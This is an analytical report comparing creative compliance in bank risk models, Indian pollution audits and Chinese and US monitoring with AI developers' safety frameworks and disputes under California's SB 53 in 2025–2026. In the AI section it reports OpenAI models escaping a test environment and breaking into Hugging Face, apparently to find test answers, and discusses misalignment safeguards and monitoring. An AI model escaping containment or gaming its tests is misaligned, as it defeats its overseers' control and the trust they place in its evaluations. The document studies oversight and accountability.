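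*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) reports the number of exceptions at 16 large commercial banks from 2002 to 2013. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 exceptions a quarter. The banks averaged 0.09 before the financial crisis, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 afterwards. Much of the increase during the crisis was probably due to honest error, since markets moved far more than anyone's data had suggested.

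To distinguish unexpected losses from deliberate underreporting of risk, Begley and colleagues controlled for whatever affected all banks in a given quarter and for each bank's usual accuracy. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation in the sample), it had on average 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. Taking bigger risks would not explain this, because an honest bank that takes bigger risks reports a higher value at risk.

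A bank's model might still fail just when its capital is low, for example because the crisis caught the bank unprepared. Begley and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing banks on either side of the line between the green and yellow zones, whose models should be of about the same quality. A bank just inside the green zone has a strong reason to report cautiously so that it stays there, while a bank that already expects to enter the yellow zone has less reason to. Banks on the yellow side had 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, against 0.28 on the green side. But only 24 of the observations fall on the yellow side, and a bank with several recent exceptions may simply have a worse model. The result holds when they compare only banks closer to the line, which eases the second concern but leaves even fewer observations.

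The small penalty may explain why back-testing did not deter more underreporting. Required capital is roughly three times the ten-day value at risk, and exceptions raise the multiplier to at most four. If the true value at risk is $100 million, an honest bank needs $300 million in capital, while a bank that reports $80 million needs only $240 million. If returns follow a bell curve, the underreporting bank will have about eight exceptions a year, compared with two or three for the honest bank, so its supervisor will probably notice. But even at the maximum multiplier it would then need $320 million, only $20 million more than the honest bank, and until then it would have held $60 million less. The threat of losing permission to use its own model matters more than the multiplier.

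*The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013), the broadest but least conclusive study, covers 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010. After supervisors approved a bank's models, its average risk weight fell by about 2.9 percentage points, from a typical level of 51.5 per cent. That drop would raise the average bank's capital ratio from 10.6 to 11.2 per cent without any new capital.

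Mariathasan and Merrouche consider four explanations for the fall in risk weights at banks using their own models: the banks moved into safer assets, measured risk more precisely, used faulty models, or manipulated the weights. Their case for manipulation is circumstantial. The fall was concentrated in banks with little capital. It was smaller in countries with strict external audits and larger where supervisors had many such banks to oversee, and neither factor should matter much if the banks had simply made honest mistakes in their models. Among banks that later failed or needed rescuing, those on fixed weights reported rising risk beforehand, while those with little capital and their own models reported falling risk.

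The study's weak point is its data on what the banks owned. Detailed loan categories were available for so few banks that including them shrank the sample to 148 observations. The average effect was then no longer statistically significant in the full model, although it persisted for banks with little capital. Reported bad loans did not rise at those banks, which seems to be evidence that their models were not faulty, but Mariathasan and Merrouche point out that weak banks may be slow to admit that a loan has gone bad.

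### Conduits and Repo 105

A biased estimate is difficult to prove, but some banks left a clear legal record of how they had arranged their affairs to fit the rules. The largest example is the *conduit*, a separate company that a bank set up to buy loans and securities. The conduit paid for these with asset-backed commercial paper, short-term debt that it usually had to replace every 30 days or less. By July 2007 conduits had $1.3 trillion of this debt outstanding, according to *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013).

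Investors bought the paper because the bank guaranteed it. If the bank gave a credit guarantee, promising to repay investors whatever happened to the assets, it needed as much capital as if it had kept the assets itself. If it gave a liquidity guarantee, it needed at most a tenth as much, because it had to pay only if the assets were not in default, and investors were supposed to bear the losses on bad assets. But banks defined default by slow-moving measures such as the share of late payments, so the paper nearly always matured, and the bank repaid it, before the assets counted as in default. A liquidity guarantee was therefore worth about as much to investors as a credit guarantee.

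When investors stopped buying the paper in August 2007, the banks had to bear most of the losses. No investor with a liquidity guarantee lost money. Acharya and colleagues estimate that commercial banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, assuming the assets lost 5 to 15 per cent of their value.

The motive is clearer here than in the studies of risk estimates. Banks with less equity relative to their assets issued more of this commercial paper, and banks in Spain and Portugal, where a liquidity guarantee did not reduce capital requirements, did not set up conduits. American regulators considered a large increase in the requirement and decided against it in 2004, so the banks could fairly say that officials had approved the lower charge. However, officials had approved it for a lower risk, and the banks had written the contracts so that the risk stayed with them.

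Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in September 2008, used an accounting rule in a similar way. Banks often raise cash through a *repo*, in which they sell securities and agree to buy them back a few days later. Accountants normally treat this as a loan. In its "Repo 105" transactions, Lehman handed over securities worth at least $105 for every $100 of cash, and took the position that American accounting rules at the time let it record a sale. Shortly before the end of a quarter, it used the cash to pay off other debts. After publishing its accounts, it borrowed again to buy the securities back.

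Anton Valukas, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, reported in 2010 that Lehman had removed about $39 billion from its balance sheet in this way at the end of 2007, $49 billion in the first quarter of 2008 and $50 billion in the second. Lehman reported second-quarter net assets of 12.1 times its equity, but the ratio would have been 13.9 without these transactions. Lehman could not find an American law firm that would confirm they were true sales, so it carried them out through its London subsidiary and relied on an opinion under English law.

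### Comparisons, leverage ratios and floors

Confidence in banks' own models fell after the financial crisis. Average risk weights at Europe's 50 largest banks dropped between 2008 and 2014 even though lending was becoming riskier in most countries, according to an article on VoxEU, an economics website. Regulators responded by checking the models more closely and by limiting how far the models could lower banks' capital requirements.

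Back-testing works less well for loans than for trading, because defaults are rare. In the German data, about 0.53 per cent of the supposedly safest borrowers defaulted each year, nearly nine times the banks' estimate. Even at that rate, a supervisor looking at 100 such borrowers would have a 59 per cent chance of seeing no defaults in a given year, assuming defaults are independent. German supervisors assessed models one at a time, while Behn and colleagues could pool all of them. The supervisors also could not see the interest rates that made the estimates look suspicious. The European Central Bank has since carried out more than 200 on-site examinations of internal models.

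Supervisors can learn faster by giving several banks the same test portfolio and comparing their estimates. Britain's Financial Services Authority did this and found a wide range of capital requirements for the same assets, as Mariathasan and Merrouche report. The comparison identifies banks whose estimates are unusually low, but it does not show which estimate is right or make any bank change its own. Plosser and Santos warn that banks expecting a comparison may start to report what they think the others will report. The estimates would then converge without becoming more accurate.

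A *leverage ratio* compares capital with total unweighted assets, so it requires no estimates. In an earlier version of their study, subtitled *Evidence from 2007-10*, Mariathasan and Merrouche found that the risk-weighted ratio better predicted bank failures under Basel II when the risk of a crisis was low, and the leverage ratio did better when it was high. Even a measure this simple is open to creative compliance, as shown by Repo 105, which existed to improve this kind of ratio.

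The main remedy for low estimates is the *output floor*, which the Basel Committee agreed in 2017. Under this rule, a bank's own models cannot reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of what the standard weights would give. The EU is introducing the floor gradually, from 50 per cent in 2025 and 55 per cent in 2026 to 72.5 per cent in 2030, with temporary concessions for some loans after that. Britain has postponed the floor until January 2027. It is therefore too early to know how the full floor will affect banks' behaviour.

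Critics argue that simple floors distort lending, and the arithmetic supports them. Suppose a bank lends only to companies with a standard weight of 100 per cent, and its models set capital at an average of €4 per €100 of lending. The floor raises this to €5.80. As long as the floor applies, every additional €100 of lending also requires €5.80, whether the models would have set €2 or €10. This gives the bank a reason to choose the riskier borrower, who pays more interest, which is the problem internal models were meant to solve.

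The German banks' models did not measure risk accurately either. For the safest quarter of borrowers, actual defaults implied a charge of €6.10. A charge of €5.80 would have been much closer to that than the banks' own €1.90, though it would have been far too low for the riskiest quarter. The choice is between a crude rule and a refined one that banks can bend. Behn and colleagues lean towards simpler rules but do not claim to have shown that society would be better off with them, since the banks with internal models also increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to the others, and some of that lending may have been valuable.

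### How far the comparison with AI goes

An AI developer, like a bank with an internal model, chooses its own method of measurement and benefits from a low result. The bank studies suggest that results can drift downwards under these conditions without anyone fabricating them, and that they drift most at the firms under the most pressure. That would be a reason for AI regulators to pay particular attention to developers that are short of money or behind their competitors. Regulators could also check whether a developer's scores were consistently lower than those obtained by several independent teams, although differences in elicitation would make a gap harder to interpret than in the American loan data.

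The larger difference is that a bank's errors eventually show up in its losses. A bank that understates the risk of thousands of loans will see more defaults than it predicted, which is how researchers found the bias. AI catastrophes may provide no such correction. If a developer put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.06 per cent and the true figure was 0.53 per cent, the same error as for the safest German borrowers, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 99.4 per cent on the developer's estimate and 94.8 per cent in reality. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore do little to show which figure was right, and a catastrophe would be evidence of the error only after the harm had occurred.

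Outsiders can disprove a claim about a model's ability much sooner, by getting the model to do what its developer said it could not. But the developer's estimates of how likely someone is to use that ability, and how much damage would follow, still depend largely on judgement.

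## Field experiments and monitoring data on environmental audits

Economists ran an experiment on environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, whereas those who studied banks had to rely on existing differences between banks. They changed who chose and paid the auditors at some Gujarat factories, left the old arrangement in place at others, and sent independent engineers to measure emissions from both groups.

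### Auditors whom the factories hired

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. The more polluting plants each had to hire and pay a private audit firm. The firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

The court foresaw the conflict of interest and added safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were still unreliable, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants paid about 24,000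 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at the textile plants that made up most of the sample, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that appeared to be subject to these audits, and ran through 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed about half of the plants under a new system with four parts:

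- Each plant had to use an auditor that the researchers assigned at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from technical colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days later. The researchers called these second measurements *back-checks*. The colleges audited a different class of plant, so they were not competing for the same clients.
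- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
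| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent did.

*Bunching*, a cluster of results just below a limit, is a common sign of gaming, but it can have innocent causes. Plants may clean up only as much as the law requires, or officials may have set the limit at a level that most plants already met. In either case the back-check readings would have bunched too, but they did not. They also included more very low readings than the auditors had reported. Auditors who had not taken a measurement apparently found it easiest to write down a number slightly under the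 limit, even for much cleaner plants.

### What made the auditors more truthful

Audit firms could work under both systems at once, and in the second year 15 of the 34 did. A given firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system than at its plants under the old one. Because this compares each firm with itself, the gap cannot come from the new system attracting more honest or skilled firms. The extra income cannot explain it either, because a firm could have spent that money on better work for all its clients.

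This evidence is less firm when the researchers compare each reading with its back-check to account for real changes in pollution. In that comparison, the new system raised reported pollution by 0.21 standard deviations across all firms. The estimate within the same firms is 0.15 and is not statistically significant.

Every plant in the new system received the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and some would probably fail alone. Without back-checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and keep inventing readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even with back-checks.

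Pay for accuracy began a year after the other changes, and reported pollution jumped at that point by about 0.26 standard deviations in the new system relative to the old. This is some evidence about the effect of that pay, but weaker than a separate random trial would have given, because something else could have changed at the same time.

### What the factories did

About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. One measure of organic pollution in waste water had a standard deviation of 203 milligrams per litre, so a reduction of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the limit of 30. The average difference depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest readings. They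 argue that those readings were genuine because the same plants had polluted heavily before.

The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, which matches how the regulator punished violations. It rarely threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity for pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, but took one of these steps more than 70 per cent of the time when pollution was over ten times the limit. Accurate reports therefore gave moderate polluters little reason to change, but they worked on the worst plants because the threat of punishment was credible. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had disconnected nearly 10 per cent of the plants from their utilities.

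The reform did not solve the problem of plants that submitted no audit. About 30 per cent of plants in each group submitted none in a typical year, usually claiming that the rule did not apply to them. The worst polluters may have been the least likely to submit one.

The auditors who invented readings committed falsification, but the plants' conduct is harder to classify. A plant that hired the cheapest certified auditor and asked no questions had arguably met its duty to commission an audit while making sure it learned nothing, which is creative compliance. But a plant that agreed on the readings in advance was a party to the fraud.

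Duflo and colleagues report in a later summary that the Gujarat government officially adopted the reforms in January 2015.

### Why extra inspections achieved less

The same researchers ran a second experiment in Gujarat at about the same time, on the government's own inspections (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). They doubled the rate of inspection for some plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, and they suggest this was because the extra visits went to the wrong plants.

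When inspectors chose which plants to visit, they went to half of them less than once a year and to the ones they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues estimate, using a statistical model based on the experiment, that the regulator's targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The regulator's penalties help to explain the difference. A visit is most likely to change a plant's behaviour if the inspector finds something the regulator will punish, and the regulator reserved harsh penalties for extreme violations. If one plant in ten is an extreme violator, inspectors will find one on average in ten random visits, but may find several if they use their knowledge of the area to choose the plants.

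Assigning auditors at random helped because it stopped plants from choosing a lenient one, but random assignment was much less useful for deciding where to send inspectors. Yet the regulator also had poor information about pollution, and the model suggests that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. Truthful audits therefore complement targeted inspections, because inspectors can use them to decide where to go. An AI regulator with only a few large developers could inspect all of them, so it would mainly have to decide which models and risks to examine most closely.

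### Clean air every sixth day

Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls properly during the visit and switch them off afterwards. Researchers can rarely detect this kind of timing, because they need to know what happens when nobody is measuring. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellites to detect it.

Under the US Clean Air Act, counties must keep airborne particulates below national limits. Measuring them requires people to collect and analyse filters, so the EPA lets many monitoring sites operate only one day in six. It publishes the dates a year ahead. Zou compared satellite readings on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 of these sites between 2001 and 2013. Particulate pollution was 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days and about the same on each of the five unmonitored days.

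Weather and traffic do not follow a six-day cycle, so an innocent explanation is unlikely. Zou also checked places where nobody would gain from the gap. It did not appear around sites that measured every day, or around monitors that mostly followed the six-day calendar but tracked pollutants with no legal limit. When a site closed, the gap around it disappeared.

The average gap is small, but it exceeded 7 per cent when a county's fine-particulate level in the previous month was above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. With a gap of that size, a county could appear to comply while breaching the limit. If its monitors recorded 14.5 micrograms and pollution was 7 per cent higher on the other five days, its true average would be about 15.3.

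Factories would struggle to coordinate this among themselves, and they rarely see the previous month's readings. Local governments do see them and face penalties if a county fails. Zou found that on monitored days local governments were 10 per cent more likely to issue a public air-quality warning, which asks residents to drive less and save energy. The increase amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so warnings can explain just part of the gap.

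This is a fairly pure case of creative compliance. The monitors recorded the air accurately, and a city may lawfully ask its residents to drive less on any day. But the limits exist to protect people who breathe the air on all six days. An AI developer could do something similar by keeping its filters strict while outside evaluators had access and relaxing them afterwards.

More frequent measurement seems to help. At sites that measured one day in three, the gap was under 0.3 per cent and not statistically significant, although Zou found signs of gaming at some of them. An unpredictable schedule should also work, but the EPA chose a fixed one to avoid the administrative cost of random dates.

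### Chinese cities before and after automatic reporting

Chinese city officials could interfere with the numbers more directly. Their promotion depended partly on meeting environmental targets. Until the central government automated the system, their own staff collected the readings and submitted them without outside checks. In 123 cities that automated by January 2014, monitoring stations began sending their data straight to the central government in real time.

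Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings from 654 stations just before and just after the change. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of particulates, jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 per cent of the average afterwards. The instruments that measured PM10 had not changed, and satellites detected no increase in pollution on those dates. The jump was even larger in cities that waited for the government's deadline to switch, which suggests that it did not result from cities choosing a convenient date.

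Greenstone and colleagues had good enough data to examine 74 cities individually, and found statistically significant under-reporting in only 33 of them. It was more common in poorer and more polluted cities. The misreporting also closely matched cities' incentives. PM10 determined a city's official pollution index more than 90 per cent of the time. After automation, reported levels of two other pollutants, which seldom affected the index, rose much less than PM10 or not measurably. The automated PM10 readings did not bunch below the official thresholds.

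Officials could falsify readings or, more subtly, leave out bad hours. Before automation, a daily average needed only 12 hours of readings. If pollution was 60 micrograms for half the day and 140 for the other half, an official who dropped the worse half could report 60 instead of the true average of 100. The new system required 20 hours, so dropping the four worst hours would still give 92. The change in the minimum does not explain the jump in readings, according to the study, so most of the under-reporting probably involved deliberate selection or false numbers.

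The evidence on companies is more ambiguous. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, studied coal plants with automatic monitors in their chimneys. After stricter limits on sulphur dioxide took effect in July 2014, the concentrations recorded by the monitors fell by 13.9 per cent. Satellite readings fell by about half as much on average, and the two measures agreed less in areas where the limits had tightened most. Some plants may have tampered with their monitors, but satellites also detect sulphur dioxide from other sources, so the discrepancy does not prove tampering.

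### A few monitors and a few large clients

Automatic reporting did not stop people from tampering with the instruments. Officials in some Chinese cities sprayed water near the sensors, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into them. In 2016 the central government therefore handed nearly all of its roughly 1,500 stations to six specialist companies. It chose and paid the companies itself, and assigned each company cities in several provinces to keep it from growing close to local officials.

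Cities could still offer the companies other work. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that after the reform, a city became more likely to sign a contract with the company that ran its stations than with the other five. These contracts were mostly for separate monitoring work in industrial zones and less urban areas. The chance of signing one in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 per cent. After a city signed such a contract, its stations reported less pollution, but satellite readings did not change. The increase in contracts came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion.

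No one in the study observed a company altering a reading, so the collusion is an inference from these patterns. The inference is strong because a real improvement should also have appeared in the satellite data. By a rough calculation, the contracts undid 65 to 130 per cent of what the reform had achieved in the cities that signed them. Awarding a contract to a qualified company is lawful on its face, so a city could follow the wording of the reform and still defeat its purpose, although any company that altered readings in return was falsifying data.

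If AI regulators borrowed only central payment and assignment from the Gujarat reform, they would remove one source of pressure on evaluators, but a developer could still offer an evaluator consulting work, early access to models or jobs for its staff. A rule against such ties would help, though Fisman and colleagues suggest that a similar rule in China might have discouraged companies from bidding for the monitoring work.

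Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms and hundreds of plants, so an auditor who annoyed one client could find others. AI has only a few large developers and specialist evaluators, and developers mostly choose who tests their models. Random assignment would change little if only two or three organisations were qualified to test for biological risks. An evaluator also needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that longer assignments may suit industries where getting to know a client is expensive. They add that auditors in a concentrated market may have a stronger reason to protect their reputations, but that recent American experience shows this incentive is not enough without oversight.

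Bunching is harder to detect with so few firms. A single score just under a developer's own limit proves little. If honest scores fell in that range a fifth of the time, as the particulate back-checks did in Gujarat, five such scores in a row would happen by chance about once in 3,000 cases. But a regulator might wait years for five comparable scores from one developer, and the developer could change its tests in the meantime.

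Back-checks should carry over better to AI, because a regulator could afford to check every major model instead of a random fifth. A second team can also test exactly the same version of a model, whereas a factory's emissions vary from day to day. The Gujarat engineers repeated the auditors' measurements by the same method, which worked because the method was sound and the auditors were not using it honestly. An AI team that only repeated a developer's test would expose an invented score but not weak elicitation, so it would also need to run its own tests.

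## Disputes over particular AI releases, 2025 and 2026

Nobody has run anything like the Gujarat experiment on AI developers. The closest evidence is a set of public disputes in which critics compared a release with what the developer had promised, and the developer usually replied. No court or regulator has publicly ruled on any of them.

These disputes are a poor guide to how common creative compliance is. The Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks AI companies' safety policies and looks for violations, raised most of them, and nobody has counted the releases in which developers kept their promises. The disputes also overrepresent developers that make specific promises or disclose a lot, because critics can check a numerical limit but find little to dispute in a vague framework. The developers that promise least may never appear. Outsiders also see only the documents, not the discussions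 behind them, so they can rarely tell creative compliance from an honest mistake.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the misalignment safeguards

An early dispute under SB 53 concerned one line in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety document. OpenAI uses the framework to rate a model's dangerous abilities as High or Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. For large-scale internal deployment of such a model, the framework's responses include "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". A *misaligned* model pursues aims its developer did not intend, so these safeguards protect against the model itself rather than against customers who misuse it.

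On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The model completed 80 per cent of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, where at least one success in 16 attempts counted as a pass. GPT-5.2-Codex had completed 53 per cent. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model qualified as High but could not rule it out.

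OpenAI had strengthened its protections against misuse but had much less protection against misalignment. It monitored employees' use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. In a note, it wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" *long-range autonomy*, roughly the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

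The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53, that its substitute tests had not shown long-range autonomy, and that its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed.

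OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework. The requirement appears in a table with separate columns for capability, risk and safeguards, and the phrase about autonomy is in the risk column. Elsewhere, the framework calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has both long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category.

The critics' reading is stronger, though, because the safeguards column contains no condition about autonomy. The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can use to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient, so low autonomy is a way to meet the requirement, and OpenAI would still have had to make that case in a safeguards report. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary written when the framework came out and before the dispute, also described cybersecurity as the only category that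 triggers safeguards of this kind.

Even under OpenAI's reading, the evidence on autonomy was mixed. Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, found that it solved none of a set of challenges that required it to plan and carry out multi-stage attacks. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that it was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. Neither result shows whether the model could have carried out a serious attack without direction.

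OpenAI's conduct is about as consistent with an honest drafting error as with creative compliance. A company trying to avoid its duties could have withheld the High rating, since there was no definitive evidence for it, but OpenAI published both the rating and its interpretation of the framework. However, it explained the ambiguity only on releasing the model, at which point the narrower reading spared it work. As Calvin pointed out, it could have amended the framework first. Internal messages showing when OpenAI noticed the problem would be better evidence of its motive than anything in the system card.

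It is also unclear whether the promise was legally binding. In February, Nolan described the commitments in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as binding under SB 53. In May, OpenAI named a different document as its framework under that law, and by July Nolan was calling the Preparedness Framework voluntary. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

### The "Critical" threshold

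OpenAI made a much more demanding promise about models that reach the Critical level. It would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards for them. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

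OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that a pair of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had just released, and the other was a stronger model that it had kept in-house. The models were apparently looking for the answers to their test. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that several safety experts thought the incident met the definition of Critical. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, noted that the models had worked alone over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws.

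Johnston also acknowledged that OpenAI could dispute this. The words "all severity levels" might require proof that a model can find the most serious kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core. The definition also refers to "many" systems, and the attack mainly targeted one company. The part about new kinds of attack fits the incident better, but OpenAI could still argue over whether the strategy was new and how well defended the target was.

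OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It did not explain why the attack left that rating unchanged. In the same post, it said it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a later model that was not involved in the attack.

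OpenAI then paused only the internal activities with Astra that did not meet new security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September as its first Critical model, after concluding that Astra's safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

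Whether this counts as halting development depends on when OpenAI had "specified" the necessary standards. If its new security requirements were those standards, it was free to continue any work that met them. This reading seems fair, and the pauses were expensive. But OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026. So OpenAI was deciding what a Critical model required when it already had a model that might be Critical, and when any delay would have been costly.

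The attack also revived the argument about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had said in February that misalignment safeguards were unnecessary without long-range autonomy, and Johnston now asked where those safeguards were, since these models clearly had such autonomy. OpenAI had separately described an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods, and had paused access to it after seeing unwanted behaviour. The company did have some monitoring, but by its own later account this focused on internal deployments and major training runs, and did not cover every use of a model with tools.

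The framework's wording may also not cover the situation in which the danger arose. It requires misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment", but the models escaped during a test, which OpenAI could argue is not a deployment. The safeguards were nonetheless meant for models that can break out of a test environment.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to particular safeguards if a model reached particular abilities, and to a pause if it could not provide them. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. It said the new framework was for complying with the law, while the older policy would remain voluntary and might exceed or differ from legal requirements. In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of the voluntary policy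 without the commitment to pause.

In the Midas Project article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher argues that Anthropic kept its detailed promises where the law could not enforce them. She says the compliance framework is much thinner than the voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* praises Anthropic's strong elicitation and comparatively detailed framework but urges the company to reverse its retreat on pausing. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told TIME that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

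Anthropic was legally free to drop its promise to pause, because SB 53 binds a developer to the framework it publishes under the law, and the promise was in a separate voluntary policy. Using the voluntary policy as the SB 53 framework would have changed less than Gallagher's argument implies, since Anthropic could still have removed the pause by publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days. Keeping the two documents separate mattered mainly in the weeks before version 3.0, when failing to pause would have broken a public promise but not the law.

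Companies also have ordinary reasons to write a separate legal document. Each law has its own definitions, which rarely match a company's. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, while SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk has a much lower threshold. One legal document can cover both California and the EU. A company may also want to publish ambitious goals it may not meet, and its lawyers would probably remove them if every failure could bring a penalty.

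The voluntary promises are still unenforceable, which is Gallagher's main concern. But Anthropic said openly which document was meant to comply with the law, so a careful reader would not have taken the voluntary policy for a legal commitment. A company that advertised its voluntary policy while hiding that the binding one was weaker would be much closer to creative compliance. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might then also apply to the company's statements about its voluntary policy.

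Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, explained why the company changed it. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the original policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic had found that a model crossed certain thresholds, it might have had to slow down while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

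Karnofsky's account is good evidence that people inside an AI company actually felt the incentive to find low capabilities that economic theory predicts. It is weaker evidence that the company resisted that incentive. The German banks' estimates were too low where capital depended on them, possibly because of many small decisions that each looked reasonable, and someone involved in such a process could easily miss the overall effect. Karnofsky was also defending a controversial change made partly because of this pressure.

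The pressure is a serious argument for version 3.0. If a dangerous score no longer forces a company to stop, its staff have less reason to avoid finding one, and the published results may become more accurate. But an accurate score then does less to restrain the company. An outside evaluator with no stake in the release would relieve the pressure while keeping the requirement to stop, but Anthropic could not have made its competitors accept the same requirement.

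### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

OpenAI published its own legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026. OpenAI (2026) said the document explains how its practices fit the laws in California and the EU, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. OpenAI designates the new document as its framework under SB 53, so the commitments in it are binding in California. The document covers four categories of risk and describes up to three tiers of severity in each.

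OpenAI did not publish a tier in any category for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full release in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project counted these omissions as at least three violations of SB 53. The group particularly objected to the lack of a loss-of-control assessment two months after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance and that it publishes its findings in system cards and frameworks.

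Forlini reports that OpenAI committed to assigning each new model a tier in every category. The text is looser than that. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that it publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports when a model launches. It did not expressly promise to publish the tier itself. For some categories, readers could also work out the answer from the ratings OpenAI did publish:

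| Category in the legal framework | Tiers it defines | Equivalent rating in the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | High matches Tier 2 and Critical matches Tier 3, almost word for word |
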